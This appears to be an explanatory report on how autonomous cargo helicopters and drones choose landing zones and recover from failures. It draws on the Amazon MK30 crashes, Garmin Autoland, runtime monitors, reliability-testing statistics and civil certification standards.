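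Fixed-wing aircraft usually have more time than helicopters to respond to an engine failure. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes an MQ-9A drone whose engine failed in August 2025 as it returned from a 19-hour mission. The aircraft tried to restart the engine automatically five seconds after the malfunction and again moments later, and the remote crew then tried twice manually, but all four attempts failed. A helicopter that waited five seconds at 300 feet would already be halfway to the ground, so it has to begin autorotation before anyone diagnoses the engine. If only trees, water or the waiting platoon lie ahead, it can only choose the least harmful place to crash.

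### A blocked landing zone

A new object in the lidar scan, a message from the remote supervisor or a signal from the platoon can rule out a landing zone after the software has accepted it. While still high up, the helicopter can switch to another site or carry the cargo home, unless an engine failure or low fuel has already made both impossible.

Amazon tested this situation with the MK30, a six-propeller delivery drone with a maximum weight of 82 pounds. When the drone encounters unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, its "safe contingent landing" mode switches it to vertical flight and scans for a clear place to land, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, described a test of this mode in Oregon on 21 February 2025. Staff had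 deliberately left a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. After landing, it made an unplanned vertical ascent, began to oscillate and crashed.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, and the operator reported no mechanical fault beforehand. The drone had traffic above it and a cart below, so it needed to move sideways. If it had faced only one of these hazards, it could have descended away from the traffic or climbed away from the cart. Tests that introduce one failure at a time would not have exposed this problem.

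The unplanned ascent after landing would be the greater danger to a platoon. An 82-pound drone that rises unexpectedly can hurt somebody, but a Black Hawk can kill people unloading it.

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 delivery drone clipped an internet cable as it left a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas, FLYING reports. It then made a safe contingency landing with damaged propellers and no reported injuries. A good fallback is most useful in cases like this, where the drone apparently failed to avoid an obstacle but could still land.

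### How a runtime monitor works

Testing every possible output of a complex planner is impractical, particularly if it contains learned components. Engineers can instead add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked function that monitors the planner in flight and switches to a backup when the planner crosses a limit. The standards organisation ASTM sets out this method for civil aviation in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), which it wrote with uncrewed aircraft in mind.

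The idea is older than the standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple and dependable controller protects a more capable but less trusted one. Their paper describes five parts, which on a cargo helicopter could work like this:

1. The complex function, here the landing planner, chooses a touchdown point and an approach.
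2. An input manager checks the sensor data before the safety functions use it, for example by comparing the satellite position with the inertial unit's.
3. The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the planner's output or both with fixed limits.
4. A switch passes either the planner's commands or the backup's commands to the autopilot.
5. The recovery function, which is the backup, follows the abort path and climbs to a safe height.

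The planner needs no conventional certification, but the other four parts must meet the standard of assurance the job requires. If a planning error could destroy the aircraft, engineers have to develop the monitor, switch and backup to the strictest level. The backup can be less capable than the planner if it works everywhere the planner does. For instance, it doesn't have to deliver the ammunition as long as it keeps the helicopter safe.

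Nagarajan and colleagues also explain how to find gaps in the protection. Designers check that, at every point in the planned operation, the aircraft has a monitor that can detect the error and a backup that can still deal with it. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

Landing is difficult under this rule. Suppose a helicopter is descending at 2 m/s when the monitor detects a stump. If the system takes half a second to react and the helicopter can then accelerate upwards at 1 m/s², it sinks 1 m during the delay and another 2 m before it stops descending, so a warning less than 3 m above the stump comes too late. Descending at 1 m/s reduces that distance to 1 m but doesn't eliminate it. The backup could try to lift off again after the skids touch, but on a slope this can tip the helicopter over.

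Monitors work best when they can compare one reliable measurement with a limit. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from the German Aerospace Center in which a cargo drone may fly only over unpopulated areas, and a monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses the boundary. The monitor needs only the drone's position and a map. To check a landing zone, a monitor has to determine whether the ground is safe, which is the same hard problem the complex planner was meant to solve. Simple limits on slope and clearance catch some errors, but they can't detect mud.

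The monitor's limits also have to leave room for ordinary variation. If they are set too close to normal behaviour, control can switch rapidly between the planner and the backup. Over 1,000 landings with one real planning error, a monitor that wrongly stops 1 percent of good landings would cause about ten unnecessary aborts.

In flight tests, a safety pilot often serves as the backup, and F3269 allows a person to fill that role.

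### When one fault defeats both

A monitor's value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner. In a hypothetical example, the planner accepts an unsafe landing zone once in 1,000 landings, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the monitor's misses are independent of the cause of the planner's error, both fail together once in a million landings.

Now suppose that a tenth of the planner's errors come from bad lidar data that the monitor also uses, so that the monitor misses all of them. If p is the planner's error rate, m is the monitor's miss rate for other errors and c is the share of errors that blind both, the joint rate is:

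p × [c + (1 − c) × m]

With p = 0.001, m = 0.001 and c = 0.1, the joint failure rate is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000 landings. The shared lidar makes a joint failure about a hundred times more likely. Making the monitor ten times better hardly changes the rate, because almost all the remaining failures come from the shared data. Reducing the shared errors from a tenth to a hundredth lowers the rate to about one in 91,000.

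When an aircraft lands on unprepared ground, a second computer using the same lidar data adds little protection against mistaking a pond for a level field. Even if the aircraft also has a camera, thick dust could hide the ground from both sensors, and a navigation error could shift the measurements from every sensor aboard.

### The MK30 crashes of December 2024

Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024. The first was returning to an asphalt pad when it cut power to all six propellers 217 feet above the ground. The second did the same at 183 feet. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as already landed. It also reports that NTSB documents linked the fault to a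 software update that made the lidars more sensitive to rain.

The NTSB's probable cause for one of the MK30 crashes, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power. It does not mention rain. Bloomberg described light rain at the time, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded none in the area that day. The software update and the wrong altitude indication are well established, but the role of rain is disputed.

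The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches on its underside that closed when it touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's sources said its software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, agreed. Under that rule, one false lidar reading would have had no effect. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called the report misleading, said it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function, and denied that they would have prevented the crashes. The company now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025.

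In one test Amazon describes, engineers disable the drone's main flight computer to check that a backup takes over. But if both computers run the same software on the same altitude reading, the backup will shut down the propellers too. Sending two identical aircraft does not protect against this kind of fault either. In October 2025, two more MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, the second while the crane operator was still investigating the first collision. Investigators have not established a common cause. Still, if a cargo helicopter crashes on its way to a platoon, its operator should find out why before sending another along the same route.

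The December crashes are more relevant to how an aircraft detects that it has landed than to how it chooses a landing zone, because the drones were returning to a paved pad. Detecting a landing is harder on rough ground, where tall grass can reflect the laser before it reaches the soil and one skid can touch a slope while the other is still in the air. Amazon also found that dust at its Phoenix-area site could disturb altitude readings in "extremely rare cases". These cases could be common for a cargo helicopter landing on dry soil.

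A large helicopter's heavy rotor keeps turning for a time after the engine loses power, so the aircraft would not drop exactly as the MK30s did. But stopping the engine in flight would still force an autorotation, which might be impossible to complete safely from a low hover. Before accepting a command to stop the engine, the software should require agreement between sensors that work in different ways, such as a contact switch, a radar altimeter and a landing-gear load sensor.

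### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland is a civil system that takes over an aeroplane in an emergency, selects an airport, flies there, makes radio calls and lands. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if it detects a loss of cabin pressure or an incapacitated pilot. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now carry it, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*.

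The system was first used from activation to landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop with two pilots and no passengers, was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. Both pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the system engaged automatically because of the pressure loss, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there.

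Early reports said that the pilot was incapacitated, because Autoland announced this over the radio. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reported that neither pilot was. They chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and ice above mountains and didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator said another reason was that they couldn't switch off only some of the system's functions. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that "an onboard emergency autoland system was activated", but did not say that anybody was unconscious.

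The system had measured low cabin pressure but announced a mistaken conclusion about the people aboard. The mistake apparently did no harm here, and controllers were right to clear the way. Messages from a cargo helicopter need more care because a platoon may act on them. "Landing in two minutes, supervisor link lost" would help the platoon more than a guess about the cause.

Much of Autoland's design could carry over to cargo helicopters, including its measurable triggers, its ability to choose a destination without outside help and its announcements to other people of what it is doing. But a helicopter that loses its only engine at 300 feet has ten seconds, far less time than Autoland had when one of its radio messages announced the landing 19 minutes ahead.

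The important difference is that Autoland selects a runway whose position, length and surface people have already surveyed, and which airport staff normally keep clear, while a field has none of these advantages. Planners could survey emergency landing zones along a cargo helicopter's route and load them before take-off, but a field that was empty during the survey may have a truck parked in it when the helicopter needs to land.

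## How much testing shows about reliability

The companies and researchers who publish figures report 8, 64 or 150 flights. Tests of that size can show that an aircraft works, but a test team has to fly far more to show how rarely it fails, because a hazard such as a truck in a surveyed field may turn up only once in several hundred flights.

### What a run of successes proves

If a helicopter fails on a fraction p of its landings, and the landings are independent, the chance that it completes n landings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A helicopter that fails one landing in ten would complete eight in a row 43 percent of the time, because 0.9⁸ is 0.43. Eight successes are therefore weak evidence against a failure rate of 10 percent.

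Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 landings, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Landings without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
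| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the test results, not an estimate of the actual rate. Eight successful landings are too few to tell an excellent helicopter from one that fails almost a third of the time. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 landings if none fail and about 4,700 if one does.

A unit with 20 helicopters, each making two deliveries a day, would have nearly two failed landings a day at a failure rate of 4.6 percent. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would have one every 25 days, which is still frequent if each failure can destroy a helicopter beside a platoon.

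### One failure in a billion hours

Civil authorities use a target of about one per billion flight hours for failures that would destroy a large aircraft. The same arithmetic applies to flight hours, so showing by testing that an aircraft meets this target would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to fly that many hours.

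*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argued that no test plan avoids this problem. They used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, 10,000 copies of the system running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

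Engineers can try to predict a program's future reliability from how quickly it improves as they repair faults, but rarer faults take longer to appear. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 percent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

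Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy, such as having three separately written programs vote. If each program makes an error once in a million executions and the errors are independent, two programs will err together only about three times in a trillion. But the people who write the programs may make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than there would be if the versions failed independently.

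Testing may not reveal this dependence in a more reliable system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate a thousand times too low. Engineers could make the same mistake with a landing planner and the runtime monitor that checks it.

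Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the reliability levels people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He also argues that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

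These views are compatible because the difficulty of showing reliability through testing depends on the target failure rate. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000 landings, a team needs about 30,000 landings without a failure. The unit with 20 helicopters would make that many landings in about two years, but the platoons at the landing zones would then be taking part in the test.

Choosing a landing zone is also easier to test than controlling a helicopter, because the final choice is made about once per delivery, while flight-control software responds to new inputs ten or more times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing software against their strict target would take more than a million years if it handles ten inputs a second. For software that handles one input a day, testing would take 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second.

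They doubted that real systems would benefit much, partly because testers must also check whether each answer is right. To check a landing zone, someone may have to walk the ground with a level and a soil probe. The test inputs must also differ from one another. The Unmanned Little Bird's software made about 119,000 detailed checks in five runs, but they covered much the same airfield, so they amount to far fewer than 119,000 independent tests.

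### Where the simple formula misleads

The upper bound assumes that each test landing is an independent random sample of the conditions the aircraft will meet on missions. Test programmes depart from this assumption in several ways, most of which make the aircraft look more reliable than it is.

Repeated landings at one site are not independent. A field that is firm on Monday is usually firm on Tuesday, so the second landing adds little evidence about soft ground. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials at each site and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike results at the same site are. Suppose a company makes 300 successful landings, 50 at each of six sites. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 5.9, so the landings count as about 51 independent ones, and the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate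 rises from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. If every landing at a site gave the same result, the 300 would count as only six, and the bound would be 39 percent.

The software changes during a test programme. If the company made 200 of those landings with one version, 80 with the next and 20 with the current one, only the last 20 directly test what it plans to deliver. Even if the sites were all different, the bound from 20 landings is 14 percent. A company shouldn't have to start again from zero when an update only changed a menu on the operator's tablet. But two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed after an update meant as an improvement, so a company should have to explain why its older flights still count.

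Test sites may also be easier than mission sites. Suppose the software fails on one in 1,000 landings on dry, open ground and one in 20 on wet or overgrown ground. If a tenth of mission landings are on the difficult ground, the overall failure rate is about one in 170. A team that tested only on a dry airfield would measure a rate of one in 1,000, no matter how many landings it made.

When the count starts also matters. Scherer and colleagues write that they demonstrated their eight landings "after system integration and testing runs", and they do not say how many earlier runs there were or how they ended. This is normal in research, since early flights are meant to find faults. But any system that works most of the time will eventually succeed eight times in a row. A count is much stronger evidence if the team announces in advance when it will start and stop.

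Successful landings provide little evidence of how often the software accepts unsafe ground (its false-acceptance rate) if almost all the ground was safe. Suppose 2 percent of the sites are unsafe. In 1,000 landings, the software would assess only about 20 unsafe sites. Even if it rejected all 20, the upper bound on its false-acceptance rate would still be 14 percent. Testers therefore have to include many unsafe sites to measure that rate.

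### What the public record adds up to

The largest published mission count for Near Earth Autonomy's technology comes from a trial with a small drone. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Autonomous resupply for US military*, 16 active-duty soldiers and Marines used the company's obstacle-avoidance system to carry out 64 resupply missions at Fort A.P. Hill, Virginia, between 11 and 27 September 2019. The trial ended the first year of a three-year military demonstration programme.

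If the 64 missions were independent and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.6 percent, but the account doesn't establish either condition. All the missions took place at one base within 17 days. A Marine sergeant said that the Marines had responded by "executing almost flawlessly", but the account doesn't explain what went wrong or whether the software was involved. The programme's operational manager praised Near Earth's staff, some of whom apparently worked as safety pilots, but didn't give the number of takeovers or aborted landings. UAS Vision's *Near Earth’s Autonomous Resupply for US Military* carries nearly the same text and labels it a press release, so the two articles are effectively one source.

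SURVICE Engineering's *ULS-A JCTD Operational Demonstration* reports that the final demonstration of that programme involved more than 100 missions, including training flights, which it does not count separately. The most concrete result is that the TRV 150 drone delivered 1,024 pounds of supplies to a point 7 km away in 5 hours and 42 minutes. This shows how much a drone can deliver in a day, but it is little evidence of how often the drone misjudges the ground.

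Neither trial provides a failure rate for a Black Hawk. Head reported that Near Earth next moved the technology to a K-MAX with a safety pilot aboard, but had not yet flown it on that aircraft with a load on the hook. A small drone needs less space, raises less dust and can land on ground that would tip a helicopter over. The drone flights are useful evidence about the software's basic design, but the larger aircraft's failure rate has to be measured in its own flights.

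Some of the clearest figures come from aeroplanes and drones that fly between airfields. *Joby Aviation demonstrates autonomous Superpilot technology in Pacific defense exercise*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports more than 7,000 miles and 40 flight hours in a converted Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aeroplane. *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, adds that a safety pilot was aboard every flight and never had to make a manual input. With no takeovers in 40 hours, the upper bound on the takeover rate is about one every 13 hours.

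Unmanned Airspace's *Skyways completes BVLOS cargo flights for Project ULTRA* gives a complete count for another cargo drone, which made ten round trips between two military bases in North Dakota. All 20 flights followed one fixed route between landing sites that people had prepared.

The table applies the formula to these figures and to the helicopter tests described earlier. The third column shows the upper bound under the most favourable assumptions, that every trial was independent and none failed.

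| Test | Published amount | Upper bound | Safety-pilot takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Bird, choosing its own sites | 8 landings | 31% per landing | No count; researchers describe the flights as fully autonomous |
| Near Earth's small drone, 2019 | 64 missions | 4.6% per mission | Not reported |
| Boeing Chinook, 2026 | More than 150 approaches | 2.0% per approach | Not reported |
| Airbus MQ-72C at Huntsville, 2026 | 5 flights | 45% per flight | None |
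| Near Earth's RUC-60, November 2026 | No number of landings | Cannot be calculated | None |
| Joby's Caravan | More than 40 hours | 7.5% per hour | None |
| Skyways drone | 20 flights | 14% per flight | Not reported |

The Chinook's figure looks good partly because it counts approaches rather than full landings. Task & Purpose reported only one full landing, for which the upper bound on the failure rate is 95 percent, and pilots set the landing point. The Army's 2012 mountain flight ended in a hover above the clearing the software had chosen, so it did not show whether the ground could have supported the helicopter.

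Airbus counts its tests in events, each of which can include one flight or thirty. In an announcement carried by Seapower Magazine, the company claimed better precision in autonomous take-off and landing at its seventh event, but gave no measurements or number of landings. According to Naval News, Airbus held the fourth event, on detecting obstacles in a landing zone, at its site in Grand Prairie, Texas. The seventh was also in Grand Prairie, so some of the flights may have been over the same terrain.

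Government tests can also be hard to interpret. From 8 to 26 July 2024, Navy evaluators at Yuma tested two cargo drones for the Marine Corps' MARV-EL programme, Kaman's Kargo and the Chaparral from Leidos and Elroy Air. According to Naval Aviation News' *Program Office Completes Performance Evaluation for Medium Aerial Resupply* (2024), the companies demonstrated their prototypes' "ability to meet Marine Corps requirements". But McDonald reported that both aircraft fell short in a flight test there, apparently the same one, and the Navy later chose other aircraft.

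None of these accounts includes a false-acceptance rate for a full-size cargo aircraft. The closest recent figures are for small drones. NEUROSYMLAND had a 15 percent error rate in 72 simulated scenes, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 25 percent. The 2025 drone that used a vision-language model failed to reach a safe surface in 5 of 20 runs, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 47 percent. Tests of this size can expose a poor method, but they are far too small to show that a method is reliable enough to approve.

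### Sites that people have already surveyed

Testers can measure false acceptance without risking a landing on bad ground. They survey a set of sites by hand, label each one safe or unsafe, and fly the aircraft over them while the software classifies them. Scherer and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Takahashi and colleagues that used benchmark sites to evaluate software for finding safe landing areas, and a 2009 comparison of a camera-based method with a lidar-based one.

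A benchmark can include a much higher share of unsafe sites than normal missions do, so it needs fewer trials. Suppose the software examines 300 different unsafe sites and rejects them all. The upper bound on its false-acceptance rate is then 1 percent. If 2 percent of the sites on missions are unsafe, the risk per delivery is at most 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. Showing the same thing with ordinary deliveries would take about 15,000 landings without a failure.

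This shortcut works only if the 2 percent figure is right and the 300 sites contain the same kinds of danger as the mission sites. Surveys also go out of date, since grass grows over stumps and rain softens soil. If developers test on the same sites for years, they may unintentionally tune the software to those sites, so an outside body should keep some sites secret until the final test.

Benchmarks also exist for guidance, the task of planning and following a path. In *Guidance performance benchmarking for autonomous rotorcraft*, Mettler May, Kong and colleagues set six tasks in simple surroundings and ten in more complex urban ones, with baseline solutions for comparison. A helicopter could score well on all sixteen tasks and still accept a pond as a landing site, so guidance and judging the ground need separate scores.

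### Recorded flights and simulated ones

A team can also run new software on old lidar recordings, which is called replay. In *Dynamic landing site ranking for helicopter emergency situations*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center tested their method first on lidar data from a flight simulator, then on recordings from earlier flights of their research helicopter. Luna, Almeida and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Simple Safe Site Selection (S4) Hazard Detection Algorithm*, used helicopter field-test data to evaluate software meant for landing spacecraft.

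Replay is especially useful after a software change. The team can run every recorded approach overnight and look at each site where the new version gives a different result from the old one. But a recording contains only the view from the path the helicopter actually took, even if the new version would have turned left to look behind a tree. Old recordings are also poor evidence if the new version changes the sensor, as an update did according to one account of the MK30 crashes.

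Simulation can produce views missing from the flight data, and it can vary the wind, dust and load. Its results depend on how well the simulator copies the aircraft's sensors and surroundings. Goerzen and colleagues checked the US Army's lidar simulator by flying the same route in reality and in simulation and comparing how often the lidar lost returns at each distance. To measure false returns, they flew over a flat surface and counted every point that appeared well above it. They also checked that a radio tower became visible at the same range in the real and simulated flights.

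Even so, the simulator treated water as land, so software could pass a million simulated landings without facing the pond problem. The team ran the model of false returns only for calibration because it needed so much computing power. That was reasonable for studying routes, but the other simulated flights could not show how false returns affected the helicopter. If a simulator omits a danger that causes one failure in 2,000 real landings, no number of simulated landings can show that the real failure rate is below one in 2,000.

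If a simulator includes rare dangers only as often as they occur in life, it spends most of its computing time on landings without them. Importance sampling makes the dangers more common in the simulator, then adjusts the resulting failure rate to reflect how often they really occur. Suppose one mission site in 10,000 is a pond, but the simulator puts a pond at every second site. In 10,000 simulated landings, the software encounters 5,000 ponds and accepts 50 of them as landing zones, or 1 percent. The estimated real rate of landing on a pond is then 1 percent of one in 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about a million landings to produce one such failure.

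The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of ponds and the simulated laser reflections from them. If ponds near the front line are ten times more common than assumed, the real failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate. Another method uses a computer to search for combinations of wind, dust and sensor error that make the aircraft fail. This is a good way to find faults to repair, but it doesn't directly measure how often they would occur. The 2026 cargo-helicopter announcements discussed here give no failure rate from either method, and the drone comparison with 72 scenes simply counted successes and failures.

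### Breaking things on purpose

Ordinary flights rarely test the aircraft's fallbacks, because little goes wrong. In fault injection, engineers cause failures themselves by cutting the link, covering a lidar or feeding the software a false position. In one Amazon test, for example, engineers disable the main flight computer. The Little Bird's flights toward a crane missing from its map were similar tests, but with an obstacle instead of a fault.

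Such tests measure how often the fallback works after a fault occurs. Testers need 59 successful recoveries in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it works at least 95 percent of the time. If the fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, an unrecovered fault should then occur on no more than about one flight in 20,000. The Little Bird avoided the crane in all five runs, but at the same confidence level its true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent.

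The main limit on testing is the number of ways faults can combine. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before testers vary the stage of flight or the weather. Engineers can run most of these combinations in simulation and choose the worst for flight tests. The MK30 that hit a cart in Oregon in 2025, with another drone above it, shows why pairs deserve attention. The list of faults to test will omit any that nobody has thought of, so testers should add faults recorded during ordinary flights.

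### Letting the software decide while a pilot flies

A company can collect evidence more cheaply by putting the sensors and software on helicopters that already fly with crews. The software chooses or rejects each landing zone, but the pilot ignores its decision and lands normally. If ten ambulance helicopters each made three landings a day at unprepared sites, they would provide 3,000 comparisons between the software's decisions and the pilots' in 100 days.

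Carnegie Mellon University's *Automated Landing zone selection* describes a test in which a medical-evacuation pilot flew an EC-135 ambulance helicopter by hand while the software displayed sites it rated as suitable. The pilot commented on whether its choices were correct. An experienced pilot can spot a bad choice that looks fine in a table of slopes. The researchers don't report how many of the choices the pilot agreed or disagreed with, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the comments.

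Comparing the software's decisions with pilots' landing choices is better at finding false rejections than false acceptances, because pilots mostly land on good ground. If the software accepts a field that the pilot avoided, somebody has to inspect the field to find out whether the software was wrong, since the pilot may have rejected it for mud or simply preferred another field. The pilot and the software can also both be wrong, for instance when neither detects a thin wire.

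This kind of flight does not test what happens after the decision either. A pilot may follow a different path, and the sensors may then cover more of the ground than they would have on an autonomous flight. The software never has to control the touchdown or break off the approach when a person walks underneath. A company could use these flights to test the software's decisions in a wide range of conditions, then make a smaller number of fully autonomous landings, including some that it deliberately interrupts.

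### A test report that outsiders could use

To judge a system, an outsider needs to know what the team tested, how it chose the tests and what happened in all of them. A useful report would contain:

- the aircraft, sensors and software version, with every change made during the tests and the number of landings before and after it
- what people supplied on each flight, such as the exact landing point, a list of alternates or only a general area
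- every attempt after a start date set in advance, including cancelled flights and aborted approaches
- the number of different landing zones, with their slope, surface, plants, obstacles, weather and light, and who chose them
- the definition of a failure, written before the first flight
- every takeover by a safety pilot, the reason for it, and what a replay or simulation suggests the aircraft would have done otherwise
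- the largest touchdown error and smallest clearance as well as the averages
- the faults that engineers injected, alone and together, and the result each time
- the dangers that the simulator leaves out, and how closely its results matched real flights
- who ran the tests, who paid for them and who outside the company may examine the raw data

A military customer might have to keep some of this secret, such as the distance at which the lidar detects a wire. It could still let an independent test organisation see the full data and publish the counts. For the landing zones, four numbers would tell outsiders more than most of the announcements do. This example is invented:

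| Surveyed ground | Software accepted it | Software rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 unsafe sites | 2 | 298 |
| 500 safe sites | 440 | 60 |

The false-acceptance rate here is 0.7 percent, with an upper bound of about 2.1 percent, and the false-rejection rate is 12 percent. With both rates, a commander could compare the risk of losing a helicopter on bad ground with the chance that it turns back from a good field while a platoon waits for ammunition.

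## What regulators and military authorities require

An authority must decide how many false acceptances and false rejections to permit before it can use counts of these errors to decide whether a helicopter may fly. The limit depends on the possible consequences of each error. Civil authorities fix the permitted rate in advance. Military authorities use similar engineering but let senior officials accept a risk above a civil limit.

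### The civil method

Engineers list what each system on the aircraft does and every way it could fail, including failures that nobody would notice at the time. They grade each failure by its effect. The grade sets how often the failure may happen and how strictly the company must develop any software involved.

Under section 29.1309 of the US federal aviation regulations, a failure that would prevent a transport helicopter's continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance for these helicopters, Advisory Circular 29-2C, defines that term as a numerical probability. For software, civil authorities accept the industry standard DO-178C, which sets a level of rigour for each grade of failure severity.

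| Grade | Effect on the helicopter and people aboard | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | D | 26 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, heavy workload, perhaps injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope, and a few people may die | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
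| Catastrophic | The helicopter cannot fly on and land safely | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |

The levels differ most in how thoroughly the company must test the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's result by itself.

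Software gets a level of rigour instead of a permitted failure rate because its failures come from programming mistakes, which are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever the wrong inputs arrive. Engineers can measure how quickly hardware such as a pump wears out, but no practical test can measure a software failure rate of one in a billion. The method therefore relies on careful development to remove the mistakes.

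These figures apply to helicopters such as the AW139 and the H145. The Bell 505 and the R66 weigh less than 7,000 pounds, so they fall under the rules for small helicopters. FAA policy accepts higher failure rates for some small helicopters.

### Ground too soft to hold the helicopter

The software's check of whether the ground can bear the aircraft is more dangerous when it wrongly accepts a site than when it stops working and the software reports it, because a false acceptance gives no warning. Suppose the software accepts a meadow where a dry crust covers mud. One skid sinks, the helicopter tilts and a rotor blade hits the ground. If the software had instead reported that the check had stopped working, the helicopter could have carried its cargo home.

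With a pilot or a patient aboard, the failure is catastrophic. The helicopter guidance was not written for an aircraft with nobody aboard, since it grades failures largely by their effects on the crew and passengers. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities that drafts common guidance for uncrewed aircraft, fills this gap with AMC RPAS.1309. Under that guidance, a failure is catastrophic if it is likely to kill anyone, including people on the ground, and hazardous if the aircraft is lost but nobody is likely to die.

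The table applies those grades to the meadow. It uses the helicopter rates above and assumes that the helicopter makes one landing per flight hour, that one site in 50 is too soft, and that every landing on soft ground ends in a roll-over unless something prevents it. The last column uses the 3/n rule from the section on testing.

| Situation | Likely grade | Highest false-acceptance rate | Soft test sites needed, with no errors |
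|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot or patient aboard | Catastrophic | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |
| Nobody aboard, platoon beside the landing zone | Catastrophic | 1 in 20 million | 60 million |
| Nobody aboard or within reach of debris | Hazardous | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Nobody near, and the helicopter usually lifts off again when a skid starts to sink | Major | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |

Removing the pilot does not lower a failure's severity grade if soldiers are standing near the aircraft. If they stay behind cover until the rotor stops, the grade drops by one step and the permitted failure rate rises a hundredfold. A software change is unlikely to achieve as much with so little effort, although soldiers under fire may not want to wait.

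If a system rejects all 300 unsafe sites in a test, the result supports a false-acceptance rate of about 1 percent, which is 20 times the rate permitted in the last row. If only one soft landing in ten ended in a roll-over, the permitted rates would be ten times higher, but 1 percent would still be too high.

Engineers can also guard against a hazard with two functions that fail independently. For a catastrophic failure, ARP4754, the industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems, allows one function to be built to level A and the other to at least level C. This option matters for learned components because the draft standard for them goes no higher than level C.

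### Why trained software fits badly

DO-178C depends on tracing requirements to code and tests. A requirement such as "reject any site steeper than 5 degrees" leads to a more detailed requirement, then to a few lines of code that compare a slope with 5, then to tests at 4.9 and 5.1 degrees. An inspector can follow these links from the requirement to the code, or from any line of code back to the requirement that explains it.

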